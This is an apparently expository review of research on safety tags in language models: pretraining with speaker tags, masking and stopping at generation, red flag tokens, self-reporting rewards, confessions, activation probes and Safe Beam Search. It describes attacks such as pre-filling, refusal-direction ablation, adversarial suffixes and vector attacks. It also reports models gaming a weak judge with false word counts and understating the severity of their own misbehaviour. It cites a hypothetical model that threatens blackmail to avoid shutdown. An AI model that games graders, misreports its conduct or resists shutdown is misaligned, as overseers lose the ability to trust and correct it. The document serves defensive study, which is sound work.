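Dearnaley doesn't expect the tags to work every time. Suppose a model acts as an aligned AI 99% of the time and on human motives the other 1%. He proposes that several such models check each other's behaviour and moral reasoning, so that the group fails only when a majority fails at once. If each model fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a group of $n$ models (an odd number) fails with probability

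$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For three models with $p = 0.01$, this is

$$P_3 = 3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 = 0.000298$$

That is about one failure in 3,400, which agrees with Dearnaley's figure of 99.97% aligned behaviour. For five models,

$$P_5 = 10(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + 5(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00000985$$

or about one failure in 100,000. The success rate is therefore 99.999%. Dearnaley gives 99.998%, which implies twice as many failures, so his slip makes the idea look slightly worse than it is.

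In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, from May 2025, he is fairly confident that even models that behave well only 90% of the time would be good enough to build on, through voting, debate and other checks. Voting alone does much less for models like that:

| Models voting | Failure rate if each is aligned 99% of the time | Failure rate if each is aligned 90% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
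| 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.86% |

All of these figures assume that failures are independent, but a reader of the 2024 essay objected that they wouldn't be. People who write a training set make systematic errors, and every model trained on it will share them.

Even a small overlap between the models' failures would greatly raise the group's failure rate. Suppose each model still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a flaw in the shared data that affects every model at once. The group then fails at least 0.1% of the time, however many models vote. For five models, that is about 100 times the rate in the table. A jailbreak would raise the rate further, because an attacker can look for one prompt that works on all the models.

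Dearnaley called this a fair comment and added correlated errors to the essay's list of things that would spoil the calculation. He also replied that every method based on human feedback or design has the same problem. He said the first model only has to be aligned enough to want to improve and capable enough to help people find its flaws, for example by re-editing the training set for its successor. The reader answered that a model trained on systematic errors is less likely than usual to help much in finding them.

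The reader seems right about the voting, because copies of one model can't do much to check the data they all learned from. Dearnaley's reply is about a longer process of improvement, which works only if someone or something outside the shared data can spot the errors. Missing speaker tags may be among the easier errors to spot, because a checker can often tell who is speaking without judging whether the speaker is right.

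In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (March 2026), Dearnaley returned to the 99% case, this time for a superintelligent AI. If such an AI were aligned 90% of the time and tried to take over the world the other 10%, he would expect a war between copies of the same model, which people might not survive. If the misaligned fraction were low enough, he thinks the problem would be more like law enforcement.

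### The price of a quadrillion tokens

The speaker tags need training text written by aligned AIs, and very little exists. In 2024, Dearnaley used leaks about OpenAI's plans and published rules for scaling up models to estimate that a model with roughly human-level abilities would need about a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) tokens, or ten billion books. He calculated that paying human authors 10,000 dollars a book to write them would cost 100 trillion dollars.

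So existing models would have to do most of the work. He assumed about ten passes over the text, with a quarter of the tokens written and three-quarters only read for checking. GPT-4o then cost 7.50 dollars per million tokens written and 2.50 dollars per million read. A quadrillion tokens is $10^9$ million, so the total in dollars is

$$10 \times 10^{9} \times (0.25 \times 7.50 + 0.75 \times 2.50) = 3.75 \times 10^{10}$$

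He rounds this to 40 billion dollars and compares it with an estimated 100 billion for the training run itself. He would also like people to write a small part of the text, perhaps 0.01%, which is still a million books, or ten billion dollars at his price. These are 2024 figures, and he treats the quadrillion tokens as an upper bound because better algorithms could reduce the number needed.

He soon suggested, in the comments on the 2024 essay, that AI text might need to make up only 10%, 1% or even 0.1% of the training set, with human text making up the rest. In *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, from January 2025, he put the amount of synthetic text at roughly a trillion tokens. With the same ten passes at 2024 prices, that would cost about $37.5 million.

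Synthetic data making up a thousandth of the training text might be enough to teach a model what an aligned AI is like, but not enough for the tag that marks a quoted unaligned AI. If developers leave the rest of the training set unlabelled, the hostile robots in its novels and film scripts all speak without that tag, and the model learns that hostile AIs usually do. To make the tag reliable, developers would also have to find and tag those passages, which should be much cheaper than writing new text.

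### From tags to good examples

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) came closest to testing these tags. Dearnaley welcomed it in *The Best Way to Align an LLM* as confirmation of several of his ideas, including a model that produces its own control tags and software that uses them to steer generation. But its tags only separate good text from bad. They don't record who is speaking or whether the text is a quotation, so the experiment didn't test the quotation tag.

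In his January 2025 essay, Dearnaley kept the two classes of speaker but mentioned the 2024 tagging scheme only in passing, as one possible way to enforce the difference. His approach relied mainly on the training text. After that training, he wrote, developers would only need to make it clear to the model that it is an AI and not a human.

Dearnaley brought up a tag again in the comments on the May 2025 essay, in an argument about whether a model could learn to run a company without reinforcement learning. He imagined training the model on a complete record of a founder's thoughts, emails and decisions. Developers would put an "unaligned" tag on passages where the founder was less wise or moral than an aligned AI should be, and add commentary on what the founder should have done. The tag would mark behaviour, as in his 2023 proposal.

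By March 2026, in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley was describing the "Bitter Lesson" approach as giving a model a great deal of text about AIs with selfless goals, and his summary of it didn't mention tags. In May 2026, in *Claude is Now Alignment-Pretrained*, he celebrated Anthropic's use of documents and stories about an AI behaving well. Anthropic reports that this training, used alongside example answers and reinforcement learning, reduces misaligned behaviour in its tests. Readers objected that the documents are added after pretraining, and Dearnaley conceded that "alignment midtrained" might be a more accurate term.

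Experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) support this change of emphasis. They found that the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how aligned the model is, even after post-training. But good examples don't replace the footnoted tag. They may make a model less likely to play a paperclip maximiser, but if a user talks it into the role anyway, software has no tag to detect.

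## How is a tagged mode detected and blocked during generation?

At each step of generation, software can act on a control tag after the model computes probabilities for the next token and before the software draws one. It can read the tag's probability, change it, end the run, or go back and try again. These options can leave very different amounts of bad text.

### Reading and changing the tag probability

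At every step, the model gives each vocabulary entry $j$ a raw score $z_j$, called a logit. Software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The tag is one entry in the vocabulary, so the model has already computed its probability, and reading that probability takes almost no extra computation. Software has to read the probability before masking sets it to zero.

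Reading the tag's probability is much more sensitive than waiting for the tag to appear. Suppose the probability is 0.1% at each of 100 steps. The chance of drawing the tag at least once is then $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. Software that waits for the tag would miss this pattern about nine times in ten, but software that reads the probability could notice it from the first step.

Some schemes require software to monitor and mask two tags. In *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Dearnaley puts good text between an opening and a closing tag, so the model can leave the good mode by generating either that closing tag or the tag that opens a bad passage.

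To make a tag rarer without forbidding it, software adds a negative number $b$, called a bias, to its score. This multiplies the tag's odds by a fixed factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A bias of $b = -3$ lowers a tag probability of 1% to 0.05%, but lowers one of 90% only to 31%. Stray switches into the mode become about twenty times rarer, but the model still enters the mode about a third of the time when the context strongly favours it. Masking is the extreme case, where $b$ is minus infinity. Software can also change the bias during a run, for example to allow an angry tag in a character's dialogue and forbid it again afterwards.

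Software can stop generation either when the model samples the tag or as soon as the tag's probability passes a threshold. The second method is stricter because it stops every run that crosses the threshold, including those that would have continued harmlessly.

When a bad tag appears, software can delete the text back to an earlier point, such as the start of the sentence, and generate it again. Dearnaley describes this for numerical scores, though he doubts anyone would need such fine control. He also suggests that systems exploring many continuations at once could drop those that contain a bad tag. Safe Beam Search, a method from *Safety Pretraining*, works similarly. All of these methods take extra computing, and software must limit the number of attempts in case every continuation leads back to the tag.

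### Masking the label is not preventing the behaviour

Consider a model with a single decision to make. It writes good text with a probability of 98%, bad text with the tag 1.9% of the time, and bad text without the tag 0.1% of the time. Masking removes the 1.9% and scales up the rest, so the share of bad output is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.98 + 0.001} \approx 0.00102$$

| Policy | Good text | Labelled bad text | Unlabelled bad text | Runs ended |
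|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No control | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Masking | 99.90% | 0% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Stopping on the tag | 98% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

In ordinary use like this, masking and stopping barely differ. The share of bad text among the replies users receive is exactly the same with either, and would be the same if the system went back and resampled. A developer can choose based on whether ending a run is worse than redirecting it. None of the policies affects unlabelled bad text, which only better labels or a second detector could reduce.

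Masking works here because the model has plenty of good text to choose from when it can't use the tag, but that isn't always true. The same totals can also come from two decisions. In 2% of replies, the model writes "The machine would say", as in the paperclip example. It then writes the tag with 95% probability, or the machine's speech without a tag with 5% probability. Overall, labelled bad text still makes up 1.9% of replies and unlabelled bad text 0.1%.

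If software masks the tag after the model has written the lead-in, the model can only continue with the untagged speech. Bad text then appears in 2% of replies, as often as with no control, and nothing marks it. Stopping at the tag instead leaves bad text in 0.1% of replies, and going back to before the lead-in leaves it in about 0.10%.

This is an extreme case, since a real model would usually have some harmless way to finish the sentence, but a hostile prompt can create something close to it. The 95% tag probability would be visible just before masking, so software could mask the tag when its probability is low and stop or go back when it is high.

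### Red flag tokens

Red flag fine-tuning adds a warning tag to a finished assistant, whereas most of the tags described so far come from pretraining. Its developers tested it on three small models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5. The tag was a special token that each model already had but never used. The training data paired each harmful request with 32 harmful answers, which the developers obtained by disabling the models' ability to refuse. It also included 5,000 ordinary requests.

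The training minimises a sum of three terms. Let $\hat{x}$ be a harmful request, $\hat{y}$ a harmful answer, $r$ the red flag token and $i$ a random position in the answer. The first term teaches the model to produce the flag:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{j=k}^{i} \log \pi_\theta(r \mid \hat{x}, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

It raises the flag's probability at every position from $k$ to $i$, where $k$ is the earliest position allowed. The second term compares the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ after the flag:

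$$D_{\text{rf}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_{\ge i} \mid \hat{x}, \hat{y}_{<i}, r)\;\|\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y}_{\ge i} \mid \hat{x}, \hat{y}_{<i})\big)$$

This is zero when the trained model continues after the flag exactly as the original would have continued without it. The third term, $D_{\text{benign}}$, makes the same comparison on ordinary requests, which keeps the flag rare there. The full objective is

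$$\mathcal{L} = 8\,D_{\text{benign}} + D_{\text{rf}} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

The model keeps its normal answer and only adds a warning. The developers chose this because the usual alternative, training a model to replace harmful answers with refusals, changes its output much more. They consider such changes brittle and likely to damage performance on ordinary tasks. However, a flagged answer is still harmful until software blocks it.

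A positive bias $b$ makes the flag appear on weaker evidence, and a negative one makes it require stronger evidence. The developers describe this option but used a threshold on the flag's probability instead, which was simpler. They set the threshold at 0.001 for Llama and Phi and at 0.01 for Mistral. A flag probability of 1.9%, as in the toy case, would exceed the threshold for all three models.

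They tested the models on 159 harmful requests and counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the flag passed its threshold. The results depended on how much access the attacker had:

- **Pre-filling.** The attacker writes the opening words of the assistant's answer. The defence was nearly perfect on all three models, and software could read the flag's probability over the attacker's own words.
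- **Repeated sampling.** The attacker asks up to 16 times and hopes for one harmful answer. The defence was again nearly perfect.
- **Ablation.** The attacker has the model's weights and removes the internal direction associated with refusing. The flag still worked on Llama but failed on Mistral and Phi.
- **Continuous attack.** The attacker adjusts ten artificial input vectors over 70 steps. This extracted coherent harmful answers from Mistral. The Llama result is hard to interpret, because the attack often reduced the text to nonsense.

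The models kept nearly all their ability on standard tests. The flag also worked in longer conversations, although training had used only single exchanges. Its probability still rose when a harmful request followed several harmless turns, in contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Current agents work with much longer contexts, so this result doesn't settle whether the flag would still work in a run of several hours.

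A simpler version, which always put the flag at the start of the answer, did about as well on most of these attacks but much worse when the attacker could fine-tune the model on about 100 harmful examples. For that test, the developers stored the flag training in an adapter, a small set of weight changes that they could add back after the attacker had finished. An adapter trained with the flag at varying positions still recognised harmful answers once restored, though catching more of them meant more false alarms. The adapter did little harm to honest customers' models. One fine-tuned on school mathematics scored 61.0% without the adapter and 62.2% with it.

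The flag can also trigger reflection instead of a stop. Given examples in its prompt, a model learned to start reflecting after producing the flag. It could then turn away from the harmful continuation, or carry on if the flag was a false alarm.

### Rewarding a model for reporting itself

*Misalignment tokens*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, proposes using rewards to teach a model to mark its own bad output. The author, who isn't a researcher, suggests three levels:

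- +1 for an aligned and correct answer
- 0 for a misaligned answer with the tag
- −1 for a misaligned answer without the tag

In the post's example, researchers ask a model whether they should turn it off, and it threatens to reveal an affair. With the tag at the end, the model loses nothing by making the threat. Software can find the tag with a simple text search, but must hold back the whole reply until the model finishes. To teach the tag, the author would collect misaligned answers from an existing model, append the tag and train on them. This avoids showing the model new kinds of misbehaviour.

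The trouble is that the grader has to recognise a misaligned answer before it can punish a missing tag. Suppose it catches untagged bad answers with probability $d$ and takes the rest for good ones. The expected reward for leaving off the tag is

$$(1-d)(+1) + d(-1) = 1 - 2d$$

A tagged answer earns 0, so tagging gives a higher average reward only when $d$, the chance that the grader catches the lie, is above one half. If the grader catches 90% of a certain kind of lie, leaving off the tag earns −0.8 on average, and the model learns to tag. If the grader catches 20%, leaving it off earns +0.6 on average, and the model learns not to tag. The training would therefore produce reliable tags for misbehaviour that the grader mostly catches anyway, and discourage tags for misbehaviour that it mostly misses, where they are most needed.

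The scheme also sets no reward for a good answer with a tag. If a tagged good answer earned +1 too, the best policy would be to tag everything, and the tag would carry no information. False alarms need a penalty, but a large one would again discourage honest reports.

OpenAI researchers have tried to remove the first conflict by separating the report from the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession earns a reward only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward the answer earned, so admitting that it cheated doesn't reduce its reward. A lie in the confession might still fool the judge, but Barak and colleagues argue that an honest confession is usually easier to write and to verify. If a lie would succeed half the time, honesty earns more reward on average as long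 as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

Barak and colleagues tested this with a weak judge that couldn't count words reliably. The task required sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to write false counts such as "(12)" after its sentences. The judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers as training went on. The same judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This is encouraging, but a wrong word count is easy to check once someone points it out. Confessions also come after the answer, and Barak and colleagues describe them as a way to report misalignment, not to prevent it.

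*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates an honest reviewer from the main model in weights as well as rewards. It puts the reviewer in an adapter and switches the adapter off while the main model writes, so training the reviewer can't change the main model's behaviour. Training the main model to produce a tag may also affect its answers, because the same weights produce both.

*Misalignment tokens* is inspired by the practice of hiding a model's private reasoning from the grader, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. That rule is easy to break. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. A reward scheme for tags would need at least as much care, because the grader has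 to see the tag.

Models without special training are rather bad at reporting their own misbehaviour. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) gave four models tools for reporting it to an AI or human monitor. The tests covered flattering the user's view, cheating with a leaked answer, and tailoring advice to a user's age or other personal traits. A separate judge, GPT-5, decided which cases warranted a report. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of those cases. When their evaluation depended on using a tool, the number of reports rose to 147% of the number of warranted cases, so many were unwarranted. A model is likewise prone to overusing a tag when using it carries no penalty.

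In an example from Golchin and Wetter, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported misbehaviour as low-severity when the judge rated it as severe. They conclude that models never report high-severity misbehaviour, but this example suggests that models may sometimes report it and understate its severity. Software that acts only on severe reports would still miss such cases.

### Tracing an answer to its data

Developers can also use tags to trace where a behaviour came from. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets its own source label, a tag that records the origin of text regardless of its content. The datasets covered invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous scientific knowledge. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters on each example both as an ordinary question and answer and with a special debug token before the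 question and the source label after the answer. Developers can therefore see the label by adding the debug token, while ordinary users never see it.

The models named the right dataset for 95.9% and 95.7% of new questions, averaged over the five datasets. A small separate classifier did slightly better, at 98.0% and 98.6%, but needed an extra model. DebugLM beat all the external methods when each of 199 invented authors, or each of 14 kinds of harmful request, had its own label.

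It also handled questions that needed facts from two sources. Mo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a success if both labels appeared at least once, which happened more than 99% of the time. Instead of sampling ten answers, a developer with access to the probabilities could have the software check every source label's probability at the step where a label is due and select all those above a threshold.

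These results don't fully show that a model can identify which data taught it something. The datasets cover different subjects, so a model can often infer the source from the question alone. Mo and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts by turning two datasets into multiple-choice tests with single-letter answers. DebugLM's accuracy stayed high, while that of the external methods fell sharply. But those methods had to work from the answer, while DebugLM still had the question in its context. The test rules out reliance on the answer's style, but DebugLM could still have recognized the topic from the question.

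To block a source, the developer puts the debug token and a source label before the question. The researchers trained the models to refuse questions from the named source and answer others normally. The models refused nearly 100% of questions from the named dataset and almost none from the others. If a company discovered a bad dataset after training, it could use this method to block that source at once.

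However, the refusal is learned, so the model may not recognise that a question belongs to the blocked source, whereas masking a tag guarantees that it won't appear. The source label also comes after the answer, which makes it more useful for diagnosis than for warning. And the developer must add the labels during training, so the method can't be used on finished models that others control.

### A second detector inside the network

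A tag can't warn about bad text that the model writes without it. Software could look for the mode in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes text. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{mode} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one position, $w$ and $c$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

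To build a probe for a quoted unaligned AI, developers would collect passages with and without such quotations, remove the tags, and run the model over the text. They would record the activations and train $w$ to separate the two groups. If the tags were left in, the probe could learn to detect the tag itself. During generation, the probe would still work when software masks the tag, since masking changes only the final probabilities. In the two-decision example, it could still raise an alarm when the model writes the machine's speech without a label.

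Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, give some evidence that activations hold information that the text doesn't make plain. They studied models that write out long reasoning before answering, and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. A linear probe on the activations did significantly better than everything that relied on the text, including human readers and highly capable language models. A developer could use such a probe to stop a run before the answer begins. The probe in the study predicted unsafe answers in general, so a probe for a particular mode might work better or worse.

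A tag is similar to a probe because its score is close to a linear reading of the last layer's activations. But training with tags shapes the whole network to make that reading accurate, whereas a probe has to use whatever the network already represents. Dearnaley makes a related point about activation vectors, which are directions that developers add to a model's activations to steer it. A single direction suits a simple concept, but a category like criminality has a boundary as complicated as the world's legal codes. A tag trained on enough examples could learn that boundary. However, a probe is much easier to change than a tag, since developers can train a new one without modifying the model.

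To help calibrate both detectors, Dearnaley also suggests running the finished model over some of its training text and comparing its tag predictions with the labeller's decisions. Disagreements may reveal mistakes by either the model or the labeller.

In the toy case, suppose a probe catches 90% of the unlabelled bad text and wrongly flags 1% of good text. Stopping when either the tag or the probe signals bad text would cut bad output from 0.1% to 0.01% of runs, but would needlessly end about another 1% of runs. This assumes the probe can catch what the tag misses. If developers train the probe on the same labeller's decisions, both may miss the same passages, and bad output could stay close to 0.1%.

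## Do tags work in larger models and after further training?

Tags work in models with billions of parameters as well as in the 124-million-parameter networks that Korbak and colleagues trained. It is less certain how well they work after further training. The best result comes from a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers changed the data, added tags and used a new way of generating text, so isolating the tags' effect takes some work.

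### A control channel in a 3-billion-parameter model

In a recent direct test, Castillo and colleagues built two models whose controls sit in a separate network, Mancelle-3B (3 billion parameters) and Mancelle-400M (412 million). Each stretch of about 256 training tokens came with a list of features present or absent in it, rather than a single good or bad tag.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of patterns, many of which match a recognisable idea. Castillo and colleagues started with 65,536 patterns from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. They used a language model to help discard inconsistent or unreadable patterns, which left 16,261. They then grouped near-synonyms and dropped the most generic groups, leaving 844 features.

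A model will only learn to use its controls if they add something to the preceding text. Let $C$ be that text, $Y$ the next stretch and $F$ its listed features. A model that ignores the features can't get its average loss below $H(Y \mid C)$, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $C$ is known. A model that uses them can get down to $H(Y \mid C, F)$. The gap between the two,

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

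is what the model gains by reading its controls. To widen it, the researchers cut the training documents at 15% of the boundaries between stretches and shuffled the continuations. The preceding text was then often a poor guide to what came next, while the controls were still accurate. In a comparison at the 400M size, this made steering about 12% stronger at full strength and didn't affect fluency.

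In the steering test, each model had to bring a concept into its answers to unrelated questions. The test used 100 concepts, with ten questions for each, and a language model scored the presence of the concept from 0 to 2. With its controls set to loans and mortgages, Mancelle-3B answered a question about why Kobe beef is so expensive by comparing the beef to a blue-chip stock with a favourable credit risk.

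Mancelle-3B averaged 1.31. Two stronger open models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, scored 1.19 and 1.21 with an ordinary instruction in the prompt, and their answers were better written. Both had trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 500 billion for Mancelle-3B. Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, scored highest, at 1.61, after the researchers fine-tuned it on the same steered conversations as Mancelle-3B to follow such instructions.

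The models differed more under attack. In the first attack, a language model rewrote a suffix for the prompt up to eight times to remove the concept. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write such suffixes. The third added four artificial input vectors and adjusted them using the target model's gradients.

| Model and control | Score kept after rewritten suffixes | Concepts removed by trained attacker | Score kept after vector attack |
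|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow prompts | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

Against the weakest attacker, fine-tuning Pythia worked nearly as well as the separate channel, and its absolute score stayed higher. The channel's advantage was clear only against the two stronger attacks.

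The cleanest comparison was between Mancelle-400M and an ordinary model of almost the same size, trained on the same documents. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model never scored above 0.83. But the ordinary model was hard to steer even before the attacks, and both models kept about the same share of their original scores. So at this size, the experiment is better evidence that Mancelle-400M can be steered more strongly than that it resists the attacks better.

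An attacker who could write vectors directly into 14 of Mancelle-3B's layers removed most of the steering, leaving 28% of the score. This attack requires access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted assistant don't have.

All these attacks ran with the steering at full strength, which is a bigger gap for anyone who wants a warning tag. At full strength, the chosen concept fixes the features, so the attacker's text has little or no influence on them. At half strength, the steering barely worked, scoring 0.37 compared with 0.27 without steering. A warning tag depends on the model's own predictions, which text can influence. Castillo and colleagues list this as a possible weakness of their model, though they expect an attacker to need access to its weights.

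The researchers also tested steering away from a concept, which is closer to what a safety tag has to do. Reversing the usual signal worked best, while describing the concept's absence in words pushed the model towards the concept. None of the tests used harmful requests. The researchers kept the controls in place throughout fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether the channel would still work after a later round of training without them.

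The method also has drawbacks. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to training on the same data nearly ten times. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary 400M-size model repeated its data almost as often as Mancelle-400M but averaged 0.22 on a set of benchmarks, against 0.15 for Mancelle-400M. Labelling also takes much more computation than it does with simple scorers. It used 5–10% of the total computation for Mancelle-3B, and would take about half as much as pretraining if the model saw each text only once.

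### A tag for unsafe text

*Safety Pretraining*, by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, covers both harmful requests and later fine-tuning. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. They first scored web text for safety from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample. Two cheaper models, a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small classifier trained on those scores, then scored the full corpus. Each text received the higher of its two scores, which catches more unsafe text but also flags more harmless text. The researchers had tried using Meta's Llama models as scorers, but found that they rated harmless text as unsafe too often. One gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

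The score determined what happened to the text:

- **Score 0.** The text stayed as it was.
- **Scores 1 to 3.** A language model rewrote it with context. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- **Scores 4 and 5.** A language model turned it into a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. Another rewrite turned these dialogues into articles on ethics, which the researchers call moral education.

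In a further step, software inserted a tag, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in unsafe text but never in safe text. It added one tag for every 20 ordinary tokens, a rate of 5%. Rates of 3% and 10% gave worse results.

A tag scattered through a passage behaves differently from one placed before each sentence. Suppose the text so far is $h$, and the model gives a probability $q$ that it is in an unsafe passage. The tag takes up about 5% of positions there and none elsewhere, so a well-trained model should predict

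$$P(\text{tag} \mid h) \approx 0.05\,q$$

Even when a model assigns a probability of $q = 100\%$ to the text it is writing being harmful, it gives the tag a probability of only about 5% at each token. A warning threshold on the tag's probability therefore has to be low, and a threshold of 1% corresponds to $q = 20\%$. Waiting for the tag to appear would be slow, because about half of harmful passages would run for 13 tokens or more without one.

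Maini and colleagues read the probability instead, in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search develops several partial replies, or beams, side by side and keeps the likeliest. The safe version adds a filter:

1. For each of $k$ beams, the software takes the $N$ likeliest next tokens, which gives $kN$ candidates.
2. It runs the model on each candidate and reads the probability that the tag would come next.
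3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the $k$ candidates with the highest overall probability as text, and goes back to step 1.
5. At the end, it returns the likeliest surviving reply.

Take the question about buses again, with a single beam, four candidates and invented numbers:

| First word of the reply | Probability of the word | Tag probability one step later |
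|---|---:|---:|
| Learn | 40% | 3% |
| Buy | 25% | 1% |
| The | 20% | 0.1% |
| It | 10% | 0.2% |

The software discards "Learn" and "Buy", although they are the most likely words, and continues with "The". This steers the reply toward "The last one leaves at eleven" and away from "Learn to read a timetable, you idiot."

The filter ranks candidates by tag probability, regardless of how high the probabilities are. It would keep two of the four candidates and discard the other two even if all four led to insults or all four were harmless. A fixed threshold, like the one for red flag tokens, would avoid this. The search is also slow, because it needs up to $kN$ model runs per step, compared with $k$ for ordinary beam search.

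### Attack success after harmless fine-tuning

Right after pretraining, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%. The researchers then trained every model to follow instructions, using data that included examples of refusals. Attack success rates on four public sets of harmful requests fell to nearly zero for every model, so at this point safety pretraining seemed to make no difference.

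The difference came back when they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no connection to safety:

| Pretraining and tags | Attack success rate after the mathematics |
|---|---:|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with score 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| All these data changes, with tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |
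| Raw web text, with tags only in instruction training | about 30% |

The rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, a drop of 30.4 percentage points. Changes to the data account for 18.8 of those points. The other 11.6 come from the tags and beam search together, and the published comparisons don't separate the two. Beam search could lower the rate even without tags, because it favours the most likely reply, which after safety training is often a refusal. A run using beam search with no tag filter would show how much of the drop comes from beam search alone.

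The tagged model differed in two other ways. Its instruction training included some tagged harmful answers, which reinforced the tag's meaning. Tagging also seems to have restored the original unsafe text to the pretraining data, whereas the untagged model was pretrained on only rewritten versions of that text.

Some outside evidence suggests that tags help without the search. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared the released versions of the model and found that adding tags to the rewritten data made refusals more resistant to tampering.

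The contrast between 8% and 30% is the paper's main evidence that tags have to be there from pretraining. Maini and colleagues conclude that tags added in fine-tuning are brittle. But the model with late tags had standard pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education. A fairer comparison is between each tagged model and an untagged one with the same pretraining data. On that comparison, late tags cut the rate by roughly a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%, and early tags cut it by more than half, from 20.0% to about 8%. Early tagging still looks better, but by much less than a direct comparison of 8% with 30% would suggest.

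### When should tagging begin?

Several of the same researchers went on to study timing directly. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens each. The models began with safe text only. The rewritten text, refusals and tags came in at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The best starting point depended on how the software generated the replies:

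| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised jailbreak suffixes | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that the search works best with early tags because it needs accurate tag probabilities, and training on tags for longer gives the model more practice at predicting them. Consistent with this, a linear probe on the models' activations separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly in models that had seen tags from the start. For ordinary sampling, they suspect that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it learns about safety.

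Starting earlier also means more safety data. A model that starts 60% of the way through training gets safety data during only 240 billion tokens, against 600 billion for one that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. This is a good answer for ordinary sampling, where the middle starts did best, but a weaker one for Safe Beam Search, where the model with the most tagged text usually did best. Quantity alone might explain that result. Korbak and colleagues' comparison of early and late tags has the same problem.

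The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the others. The attack in that test searches for a string of characters that makes a particular model comply when added to a harmful request. If an early start gives the most accurate tag probabilities, it should also make Safe Beam Search most resistant to this attack, but models that started at 20% or 60% were significantly more robust. Sam and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps early training teaches the model to associate the tag with surface features of unsafe text that an optimised string can disguise.

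Early tagging also made Safe Beam Search refuse slightly more harmless requests, although a larger share of the answers it gave were helpful. In this version, the software also ended a reply if the model produced the tag, and a developer could then show a standard refusal.

### Safety training that came late and lasted

Other experiments suggest that late training isn't always as fragile as the 30% figure implies, though most of them didn't use tags. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes adding safety data to only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. In one check, the model refused slightly less than its counterpart after instruction training. After further training on preferred answers, it refused more, because it had lost less of its earlier behaviour. It also lost less of that behaviour after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Safety data added late can evidently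 protect a model, as long as it is added before post-training.

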